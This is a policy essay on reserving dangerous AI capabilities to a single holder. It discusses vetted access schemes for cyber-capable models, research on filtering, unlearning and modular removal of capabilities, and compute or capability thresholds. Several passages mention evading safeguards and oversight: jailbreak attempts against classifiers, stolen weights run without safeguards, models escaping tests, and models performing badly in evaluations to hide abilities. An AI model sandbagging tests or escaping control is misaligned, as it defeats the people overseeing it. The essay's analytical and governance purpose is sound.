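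A foreign bank should find the security conditions easier to meet. But it may have no right of appeal under the holder's national law, and a government could use access as leverage over the bank's home country. Even Euratom's rule of equal access to nuclear fuel covers only users inside the Community.

Applying is also risky for the bank, because the holder would learn where the bank's defences are weak and might pass this on to its own country's spies. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company by default keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days to monitor safety. Anthropic is preparing an alternative that would run automated checks on data stored in the customer's own systems. The bank would want something similar, with an auditor it trusted.

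A rival AI firm that wants its own code scanned should face the same criteria as the hospital. But it has more reason to worry, because a holder that also sold ordinary AI could study the rival's code or fill its order last, much as Verizon allegedly did. Structural separation would remove most of the holder's motive to do either.

The rival might instead want to sell scans to its own customers. A regulator could let it buy results wholesale, at the price the holder's own sales department pays. But the rival should not get the weights or unlimited direct access to the model. With unlimited access, it could train its own model on the answers, a technique called *distillation*, and might end up with the capability that the law reserves for the holder.

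### Project Glasswing and OpenAI's vetted access

Nobody has tried a qualified access duty for AI, but companies have been choosing who may use their best hacking models since April 2026. Anthropic itself chose the first recipients of Mythos Preview. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

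Anthropic first offered participants up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). By November, prices for the successor model, Mythos 5.2, started at $8 and $40. Anthropic made this cut without any involvement from regulators, but it had competitors, which a sole holder would not have.

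The US government soon had a say in who could join. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported that officials objected to a plan that would have raised membership to about 120, citing security and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic replied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional members with the government.

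On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. The main criterion in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) is that a successful attack on the recipient's code could be catastrophic. For most recipients, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion is a reasonable way to ration a scarce service, but a single hospital could never meet it and would depend on its software supplier qualifying. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and people to need the most advanced tools. The roughly 200 recipients are at most 0.1 percent of that number.

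OpenAI gave access to more people but varied what they could do. Neowin reported that OpenAI had opened an earlier security model to thousands of developers. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. In its example, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses when a user asks for code that exploits a published flaw. The version for vetted defenders writes the code but won't run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI at first gave only to defenders of critical infrastructure, builds the attack and tries it on a test service. Vetted defenders had to protect their accounts against phishing, and OpenAI still blocked them from using the model to steal passwords or attack other people's systems.

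Organisations without access complained mainly about unfairness. Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) quotes Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, who said that "all relevant institutions should have access" so that competition is not distorted. Michael Theurer, the bank's chief supervisor, urged the EU to request access for European banks, according to StratNews Global's *EU Should Seek Access To Anthropic’s Mythos*. At the time, only some American banks had access to Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

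The European banks would probably have lost a case under *Bronner*, because they had substitutes. Payment Expert (2026) reports that OpenAI's George Osborne wrote to the European Commission and member states offering help with cyber defence. CyberScoop reported that a product using one of Anthropic's public models had helped patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A legal monopoly would remove the rival offer and might also remove the public models, so an excluded bank would depend much more on its right of access.

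Anthropic's rules became clearer in October, when it replaced case-by-case selection with three tiers and moved existing Glasswing members into the highest.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Checking flaws, analysing malicious software, responding to attacks | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
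| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test defences | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organisations | 25 | None |

These rules already contain much of a qualified access duty. Anthropic publishes its criteria and the evidence it accepts, and it offers some applicants a lower tier while it considers them for a higher one. But it doesn't promise to give reasons for a refusal. A refused applicant can apply again after seven days, and the rules mention no appeal to anyone outside the company. Anthropic can also withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. In April it suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for this work, and such a body could also hear appeals.

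Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in collaboration with the US government, so American officials would take part in deciding whether a foreign bank could use that access to test an interbank payment system.

The export order of 12 June shows the risk of relying on the holder's promises alone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes the frustration the order caused across the security and technology industries. When the government lifted the controls, Anthropic announced that it had restored Mythos 5 for "a set of US organizations". An access duty that bound only Anthropic would not have helped foreign customers, since the order came from the government. To protect them, the statute would also have to limit the government's power to suspend the service, for example by requiring a court to approve any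 suspension within a few days.

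## Whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from general ability

An access duty determines who may use the sole holder's dangerous capability. Like every other version of a limited monopoly, it depends on separating that capability from the model's other abilities. If nobody can do this, whoever controls the AI that breaks into networks also controls the AI that writes ordinary software, so a monopoly meant to cover only dangerous capabilities covers ordinary ones too.

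### Knowledge and skill

Some dangerous abilities depend on particular facts. Someone who wants to know how a virus behaved in an experiment usually has to read the results, because they are hard to work out by reasoning alone. Other abilities depend on skill. A good programmer who has never read about hacking can still notice that an unfamiliar program doesn't check passwords properly.

Facts should be easier to keep from a model than general tendencies, since they appear in fewer documents. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suspect in *Deep Ignorance* that deleting documents from the training data works for precise scientific knowledge but not for tendencies such as a readiness to write abuse, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that such filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower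 behaviours. Hacking is neither a body of facts nor a general tendency, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether filtering can limit attack skills that are closely tied to defensive ones.

Parts of biology are the best candidates for separation. Hacking draws on some specialized knowledge, such as lists of published software flaws, but mostly on programming. Codebreaking is largely mathematics, and automated AI research combines programming, mathematics and the ability to run experiments.

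Developers have four ways to separate a capability.

| Method | How it works | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Developers delete documents on the subject before training | The ability to use the same facts when a user supplies them |
| Unlearning | Developers train a finished model to do badly on the subject | Much of the knowledge, which retraining quickly revives |
| Removable parts | Training steers the subject into one part of the network, which developers then delete | Anything the rest of the network also learned |
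| Blocking or rerouting | A second program checks requests and refuses them or sends them to a weaker model | The whole capability, inside the weights |

### Filtering and unlearning

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They used another AI model to draw up a list of terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. A strict filter then deleted every training document containing at least two of these terms, which removed 8.4 percent of the main training set. A less strict version, used for the last stage of training, had a second program check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. This check took less than 1 percent of the computation used in training.

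The tests used fairly harmless multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues noticed that always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. They therefore removed the questions that models could guess, and added a version in which the model evaluated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge, reading ability or common sense.

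The filtered models withstood attempts to restore the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models protected by unlearning could withstand. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles soon undid unlearning, even when it was not meant to restore the biology knowledge.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such retraining run costs only about $50 in computing time, which makes the filter's resistance less impressive. The right text is harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues report that the documents and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make, and that a truly dangerous set might be even harder to assemble. So most of the protection comes from the scarcity of good data and of people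 who know how to use it.

Filtered models can also use information given in a prompt. They answered well when O'Brien and colleagues provided a relevant abstract. Unlearning helped by making models worse at using text in the prompt, but no combination of defences withstood retraining the model and then giving it documents.

Filtering can be more precise than this. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With whole documents removed, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored near chance on two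 sets of medical exam questions. They were slightly worse at biology, which is closely related to medicine, but not noticeably worse at other sciences or the humanities.

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein models, which learn from protein sequences instead of human language. These models matter because they are small and their developers usually publish the weights. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the data. Larger models predicted the effects of mutations better, but as size increased, the filtered models improved only about 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, compared with 99 percent as much on other proteins.

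However, one family of viruses accounted for most of the measured loss of ability, and ability hardly changed for some other families. A legislator who ordered developers to leave out viral proteins might therefore get much less protection against a particular virus than the average suggests. Retraining also restored the lost ability for $80 at most, though the cost rose with the size of the model.

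### Removable parts

Filtering depends on correct labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that the document classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 percent of hazardous documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A developer who uses it discards more harmless documents than hazardous ones and still misses some hazardous ones.

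Their alternative is to let the model learn the dangerous subject in a place where developers can find it. They reserved a small part of every layer of the network for biology, then trained the model on Wikipedia as follows:

1. When an article carried the label "biology", training changed only the reserved part.
2. When an article came from a set known to be about something else, the reserved part was off, so the rest of the network learned to work without it.
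3. All other articles trained the whole network in the normal way.
4. After training, the researchers set the reserved part to zero.

At any given level of general ability, the 254-million-parameter model had less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered data, but it needed about 5 or 6 percent more compute to reach that level. In a companion test with English and Spanish stories, unlabelled text still mostly changed the part of the network reserved for its language, which explains why the method tolerates labelling mistakes. Restoring the biology knowledge took 350 steps of retraining, the same as with a strict filter, compared with 50 after unlearning.

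A successor gives each subject its own module. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each module has about 49 million parameters. Developers can switch the four modules on or off in any combination, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model.

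Roland and colleagues measure how much ability remains on a subject with a *compute ratio*, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needs to predict the same text as well as the model being tested. A ratio of 1 means no ability was lost, and 0 means all of it was. When only half of the training text had labels, the ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering. A model with a ratio of 0.60 still has much of its ability, because models usually improve slowly late in training. The gap between kept and removed subjects grew with model size, up to 5 billion parameters, though the researchers trained each model with 2 billion or more parameters only once.

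A monopoly built on this method could be very narrow, with the sole holder keeping the virology module and everyone else getting the rest of the model. But whoever trains the whole model has the module from the start, so the holder would have to do the training itself or supervise it closely. Filtering avoids this problem because a company that never had the documents has no such module to hand over.

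The result for cybersecurity is weaker than it looks. The cybersecurity module learned from research papers, and its score measures how well the model predicts such papers. Ordinary programming code stayed in the shared part of the network. The experiment therefore shows that developers can remove much of a model's knowledge of cybersecurity research, but it doesn't test whether the remaining model can break into a computer. Roland and colleagues warn that if two capabilities overlap enough, no method may be able to separate them cleanly.

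### Scores that rise together

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared dozens of models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. A single factor, which looks much like general ability, explained roughly 80 percent of the variation in scores.

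Suppose general ability also explained 80 percent of the variation in hacking scores. The correlation between the two would be √0.8, or about 0.89. Models two standard deviations above average in general ability would then, on average, be about 1.8 standard deviations above average in hacking. The part of the hacking score that general ability doesn't explain would have a standard deviation of √0.2, or about 0.45. One of these models would have to fall four of these smaller deviations below its expected score to be only average at hacking. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one in 30,000 such models would score that low.

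So a brilliant programmer that can't hack is unlikely to appear by accident. But the correlation comes from models whose developers were trying to improve nearly everything at once, so it can't show what happens when developers deliberately leave something out. Rathi and Radford's model is normal in most subjects but hopeless at medicine, a combination that the correlation makes look nearly impossible.

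Claude Mythos Preview provides more direct evidence about hacking. *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (Rathod, 2026) quotes Anthropic's security testers, who called the model's hacking skills "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". The same improvements made it better at repairing flaws. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* also reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks. If that is right, a developer who builds a model this good at programming also gets one that can hack.

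Beren (2026) doubts this account in *Thoughts on Claude Mythos*. He suspects that Mythos was the first model to get serious practice at cyberattack and defence through *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding its successes. Hacking suits this method very well because a computer can check whether an attack worked.

If Beren is right, legislators could limit the monopoly to attack practice and leave ordinary programming alone. That would slow other developers, but it might not be enough for long. According to the AI Security Institute, the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks two years before Mythos Preview, so skill was already rising quickly before the jump that Beren wants to explain.

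### Codebreaking as mathematics

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that researchers found with Mythos Preview. Neither attack affected systems in use. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers. The other improved on known attacks against a deliberately shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher.

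Experts had reviewed HAWK for more than two years without finding this attack. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that the model found it in 60 hours, using about $100,000 of computing. Several copies worked together, and one rejected the crucial idea as infeasible before another made it work. The researcher in charge, who mostly managed the project, had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

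Mythos Preview is a general model, so its success at codebreaking suggests that the ability comes with skill in mathematics and programming. Codebreaking is also hard to separate from keeping encryption safe, because cryptographers judge a cipher by trying to break it. The attack on HAWK exposed a weakness before any system in use depended on the scheme. If a law let only one holder have models that could look for attacks, everyone else would have a much weaker tool for finding out which ciphers to trust.

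Filtering the literature on cryptography out of a model's training data might still make the model slower at this work. No one has published an experiment testing this on a model able to produce such results, and a user could give the model a textbook.

### One model, sold as Fable and as Mythos

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that the two products released in June 2026 are the same underlying model. Anthropic did not try to remove any capabilities from it. Fable 5 was for everyone, while Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, went to a small group that defends computer systems and infrastructure.

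In Fable, separate AI programs called *classifiers* check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation attempts. When a classifier detects one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and Anthropic tells the user. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the older model can't reason well enough to complete the high-risk requests.

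Anthropic can lift its safeguards one subject at a time. It planned to give selected biologists a version of its model with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity ones still on. For users, this comes close to the separate modules that Roland and colleagues built, and it works on a frontier model today.

The safeguards had little effect on ordinary users. Rerouting happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, and in the others Fable performed essentially as well as Mythos. But a low average is compatible with heavy rerouting for some groups. If 4 percent of sessions came from biologists and security engineers, and all of those sessions triggered the classifiers and no others did, the average would be only 4 percent. Biologists were heavily affected at first, because Fable sent most requests about biology and chemistry to the older model. Anthropic said it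 had made the safeguards broad to release the model quickly, and that it hoped to narrow them.

The safeguards held up well but not perfectly. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that defeats the safeguards in general, and found none, but the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short first test. In the documentation for the two models, Anthropic calls breaking the cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

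The greater weakness for a monopoly is that Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so someone who stole them could run the model without the classifiers. If five companies each ran a model like Fable, and a gatekeeper decided who got the unrestricted version, a thief could still steal the whole capability from any of the five, and a model might still escape from a test at any of them. A monopoly on access therefore reduces misuse by customers much more than it reduces theft or loss of control.

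The same release also weakens the case for treating biology as a matter of knowing facts. Anthropic asked its models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a simple virus's outer shell, a useful step in gene therapy. The results were unpublished and Anthropic had not explicitly trained the models for this, yet its Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models. Although this is one of the simplest viral traits to predict, good general reasoning partly made up for the lack of the specialised training that a filter is supposed to withhold.

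### What the monopoly would have to cover

For biology, a narrow monopoly looks feasible for now. Only the holder would keep the specialised data and any models trained on it, while other developers would filter that data out of their training sets and keep everything else. The monopoly would have to cover protein models as well as language models, because protein models are small and cheap to retrain. It could do little about papers that anyone can already download, so the data most worth reserving are unpublished results and carefully assembled collections. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement inside a single company, whose model could consult a restricted library only when serving trusted users.

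No experiment has yet produced a model that programs well but can't hack. If legislators mainly fear criminal customers, a monopoly on access could work roughly as Anthropic's split does. If they mainly fear theft or runaway agents, they would have to reserve the weights of every model above some level of skill for the monopoly. In 2026 that would probably cover all frontier models, including their uses in offices and hospitals.

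*Codebreaking* has the same problem, and once a model has found an attack, people can also use it without the model, since it is just a few pages of mathematics. A monopoly would have to restrict the results as well as access to the AI, which means keeping secret some discoveries that honest cryptographers need. The gatekeeper would have one advantage, since a search that costs $100,000 and takes days is easier to notice than a single question. That advantage will shrink as computing gets cheaper.

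*Automated AI research* is the hardest capability to reserve by restricting the model itself, because a model that writes good software can also write software for training models. Dangerous research differs from ordinary software work in what people do with the model and how much computing power they give it. A monopoly would therefore have to cover that use, or the large computing jobs it depends on, and whether a law could define those is a separate problem.

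### Experiments that would settle more

To test whether hacking ability can be separated from general programming ability, a frontier company or a government laboratory could train four models with the same compute and the same ordinary programming material. The first would also get writing about security and practice at attacks, the second only the writing, the third only the practice, and the fourth neither. Testers would then measure how well each model writes software, repairs flaws and breaks into a test network, and how much retraining the fourth needs to match the first.

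If the fourth model programs well but can't break in, even after expensive retraining, a narrow monopoly on weights becomes realistic. If it breaks in nearly as well as the first, hacking is a by-product of programming. If only the models with practice succeed, Beren is right, and legislators could reserve that practice for the monopoly holder. If the fourth model can neither attack nor repair, separation is possible, but defenders couldn't use such a model for repairs, so the sole holder's duty to serve them would matter much more.

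The models would have to be large enough for the first one to break into the network, but the language models in the filtering experiments had at most 6.9 billion parameters. Training four frontier models in full would be extremely expensive. Removable modules might produce several of the versions in a single run, but someone would first have to show that a module can hold a skill as well as a body of text.

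Biology needs a different test because the evidence is mixed. In the experiments with small models, filtering became relatively more effective as the models grew, but Mythos-class models handled the viral shells without special training. Researchers could train a series of filtered models, up to near-frontier size, and ask each to predict harmless unpublished results. If the larger models are increasingly able to work out the missing information, a monopoly on biological data would lose its value as general AI improved, regardless of the expiry date set by law.

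## Where a law could draw the line and whether the line would hold

A statute that reserves "dangerous" AI for one body has to give officials a test they can apply to a particular model, training run or person. How much the sole holder controls will depend largely on the test. It could be based on how much compute went into a model, what the model can do, what its makers designed it for, or what someone does with it.

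| Line | Who measures | What it covers needlessly | What it misses | How people could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers report it and inspectors check their chips | Large models with no dangerous skill | Small specialised models | Splitting a run, or training on a stronger model's answers |
| Measured capability | Evaluators test the finished model | Tools that defenders need | Abilities the testers fail to bring out | Making the model do badly in tests |
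| Design purpose | Courts and regulators study documents and training data | Tools for checking one's own defences | General models that gain the skill by accident | Describing an attack tool as a testing tool |
| Use | Providers read their logs, and police investigate afterwards | Authorised tests that look like attacks | Theft, accidents and runaway agents | Running a private copy of the model |

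### How fast a compute threshold drifts

Officials can apply a compute threshold before a model exists. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would rather limit training by capability, but they point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than people at all cognitive tasks.

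Even if operations are counted perfectly, a fixed threshold becomes too high over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Suppose a model needs 10²⁷ FLOP of training today to gain some dangerous ability, and a law reserves training runs above that level for the sole holder. (Forethought's Intelsat for AGI uses the same threshold.) If the compute required falls by a factor of g each year, the ability needs 10²⁷/gᵗ FLOP after t years.

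The often-used value of g, 3, comes from models released between 2012 and 2023 and covers only pre-training, according to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For models from 2023 to 2025, with later training included, the same analysis finds a yearly factor of 16 or 60, depending on how the data are averaged. It forecasts about 20 for the following year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 and a range of 2 to 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also gives a median of about 10, by a method it describes as quite unreliable. Ten is probably the most sensible single figure, though the evidence is poor.

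| Yearly fall in compute needed | FLOP needed after two years | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 10 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 10²⁵ | 3 years |
| 20-fold | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 years |
| 50-fold | 4 × 10²³ | 1.8 years |

If the compute needed to reach the dangerous ability falls tenfold each year, then after two years a developer could reach it with a hundredth of the compute that triggers the law. The authority could lower the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, but it would then take over training that was ordinary business when the law passed. A year later it would have to lower the threshold again to 10²⁴, which is less than the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025.

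The authority could also misjudge how fast the required compute falls. If it assumed a tenfold fall each year and the true figure was twofold, its threshold after two years would be 25 times too low. If the true figure was fiftyfold, the threshold would be 25 times too high. Cheaper hardware makes the problem slightly worse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with a tenfold yearly fall in the compute required, that would reduce the cost of a $1 billion training run to about $6 million in two years.

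The line may drift more slowly for people with little compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the measured improvement may come from a few methods that help more as training runs get bigger. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, a modern design used compute 6.3 times as efficiently as an older one at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as efficiently at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but the conclusions extend to runs 100,000 times larger.

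Better training data, including text written by stronger models, is another cause of drift. A monopoly might reduce this cause, because outsiders could copy from new frontier models only if the sole holder sold access to them.

A limit on compute would not fully stop researchers from finding more efficient methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations in two well-known models. About half would still have been possible if nobody could use more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. To keep a compute threshold effective, a government therefore has to keep lowering it or restrict research as well.

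Politicians may want to raise a compute threshold. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities, and must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026 tens of models were about to pass the threshold and the Commission had still not committed to changing it.

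A threshold meant to pick out the few largest models has to rise as everyone trains bigger ones, but it has to fall if it is meant to keep a particular ability out of reach. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends regular reviews of the EU figure, but a review can't settle whether to raise or lower it until legislators have decided which purpose it serves.

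### How MIRI's draft treaty moves its own thresholds

MIRI has published the most detailed rules for moving a compute threshold, in two versions. One is in Scher and colleagues' paper, and the other is in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a web supplement to a 2025 book on superintelligence. Both describe a ban, but a monopoly would need similar rules.

Nobody would be allowed to train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or give an existing model more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance and let inspectors monitor them. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, take around a week to perform 10²² operations, so a hobbyist is unlikely to reach that threshold by accident.

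Scher and colleagues set the ban slightly below the 2025 frontier to leave a margin for drift. Their threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP is about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. That margin would last less than six months at a tenfold yearly rate of progress, and a year at the threefold rate they use. They think that without limits on research, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous and any tolerable inspection system would fail within a few years.

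The drafts therefore restrict research too, including work on better training methods, more efficient chips and approaches to AI beyond machine learning. A research division would decide which projects to ban and which only to monitor. To enforce the bans, inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside organisations. A law can define dangerous AI research, but MIRI's definition covers almost any improvement to the way people build frontier models. Scher and colleagues accept that the restrictions may have to be fairly broad within AI, but hope they can be narrow in other fields.

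The agency's director-general can change the thresholds immediately for thirty days if delay would pose a security risk. In the web version, the change then needs a majority on a council of fifteen states, which must vote if it can't agree within 24 hours. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough. A single state can block an amendment to the treaty itself, but a council majority could greatly extend what the treaty forbids in practice by lowering a threshold or redefining restricted research.

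Scher and colleagues' version lets the United States and China decide, and each has a veto. That makes it harder to extend the restrictions permanently, but a threshold that has become too high will stay too high if the two countries disagree. Both versions allow exceptions for technologies such as self-driving cars and medical technology. The web version also lets the agency test legally trained models and use the results to revise its thresholds, which is a sensible way to correct for drift.

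### Limits on measured ability

A limit on what a model can do doesn't drift in the same way, because developers reach it at the same level of ability however efficient they are. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggests perplexity as a general measure for such a limit. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models.

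Perplexity measures a model after pre-training, and later training can make the model much more capable. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training results but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open-weight reasoning models of equal perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models. Ivanov doubts we can assume the same at the frontier, but if it holds there, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress.

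Developers could also cheat. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which could be extremely capable yet have infinite perplexity. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones, so Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and perhaps retrain a model briefly to bring out hidden abilities. They still support the proposal as a start, but warn that companies would stockpile better methods while the limit was in force and could then advance very quickly if it were lifted.

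In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), also sees drawbacks in using the measure as a limit, while calling it an excellent research tool.

It is also hard to know how soon models will reach a given limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. If a law set the limit 0.1 below the current model's log perplexity, models would reach it in four and a half years at the old rate but in less than eight months at the new one.

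A more basic problem with using perplexity to define a limited monopoly is that it measures general ability. A model that predicts text very well may be good at codebreaking, tax law or both, so a monopoly on low-perplexity models would cover frontier models in general.

Tests of a single dangerous ability are much closer to what a narrow mandate needs. The AI Security Institute, for example, uses test networks to check directly whether a model can break in. But the developer already has the weights by then, so a thief or a runaway agent may take them before the test. The testers may also not try hard enough, and someone with more time and better tools might get the model to do something they could not.

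### Purpose and use

Arms-control treaties often define the weapons they restrict by their purpose. Scher and colleagues quote the international protocol on blinding lasers, which covers weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. An army may still own powerful lasers for other jobs, even if they could damage eyes. Scher and colleagues think a test based on purpose is too weak for superintelligence, since a developer might create it by accident.

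The same is true of hacking. If Anthropic's account is right, nobody designed Mythos Preview to be good at it. Microsoft's proposed limit on AI designed to break encryption has the same gap, and it might also cover a specialised tool that honest cryptographers built to test their own ciphers.

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes better use of purpose. It treats toxic chemicals as weapons unless they are intended for permitted purposes, such as industry or medicine, and their types and quantities fit those purposes. Inspectors can therefore check the chemicals themselves as well as a company's stated intentions. An AI law could similarly test whether a developer's data and training exercises fit the product it says it is building. A company that trained its accounting assistant on thousands of simulated break-ins would have to explain why. A security firm could give a good reason for the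 same exercises, though, so the test would be less effective against a security firm that lied about its purpose.

A law could draw the line at how people use a model. The provider's logs record much of that use, but an attacker may split a job into requests that each look harmless, and nobody logs what someone does with a stolen copy. The law can still punish that person if the police identify them.

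### Safe and dangerous atoms in 1946

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer helped write, is the closest historical attempt at a limited monopoly. It divided nuclear activities into "dangerous" and "safe" and proposed giving an international authority control over only the dangerous ones.

An activity was dangerous if it solved, or with small changes could solve, one of three problems a bomb-maker faces: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium of sufficient quality, and turning it into a weapon. The authority would therefore run the uranium mines and the plants that made bomb material. Countries and companies could use radioactive isotopes in medicine, operate small research reactors, and even build power stations.

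Power stations were only safe because of *denaturing*, which meant mixing the fuel with another form of the same element so that it would still run a reactor but would no longer make an effective bomb. Chemistry can't separate the two forms, so reversing this would take a large and complicated plant, which the authority would hopefully notice in time. The report admitted that denaturing was reversible, and that new discoveries might change which activities were safe.

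Many newspaper readers came away believing that scientists had found a way to make atomic fuel harmless by denaturing it. In April 1946 the State Department published a correction from a group of scientists who had reviewed the question. They said that denaturing would make a system of controls more flexible but could not provide adequate safety alone. In some cases it would make a bomb much less effective, but still possible to build.

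Denaturing has worked much better for uranium than for plutonium. Nuclear inspectors still treat uranium containing less than 20 percent uranium-235, the explosive form, as far less dangerous than richer material, because it is impractical for a bomb. Plutonium's usual contaminant, plutonium-240, tends to start the chain reaction too early, but weapon designers can work around this. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made from what it later called reactor-grade plutonium.

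If governments had adopted the plan, once this became clear the authority would have had to either leave power stations that used denatured plutonium in other hands and accept the risk, or move them to the dangerous list and take over part of the electricity industry. It could have expanded in this way without wanting more power, because its narrow mandate depended on a technical claim, half of which was wrong. A limited monopoly on AI that left filtered models in private hands would take a similar risk, because someone might find a cheap way to restore what the filter had removed.

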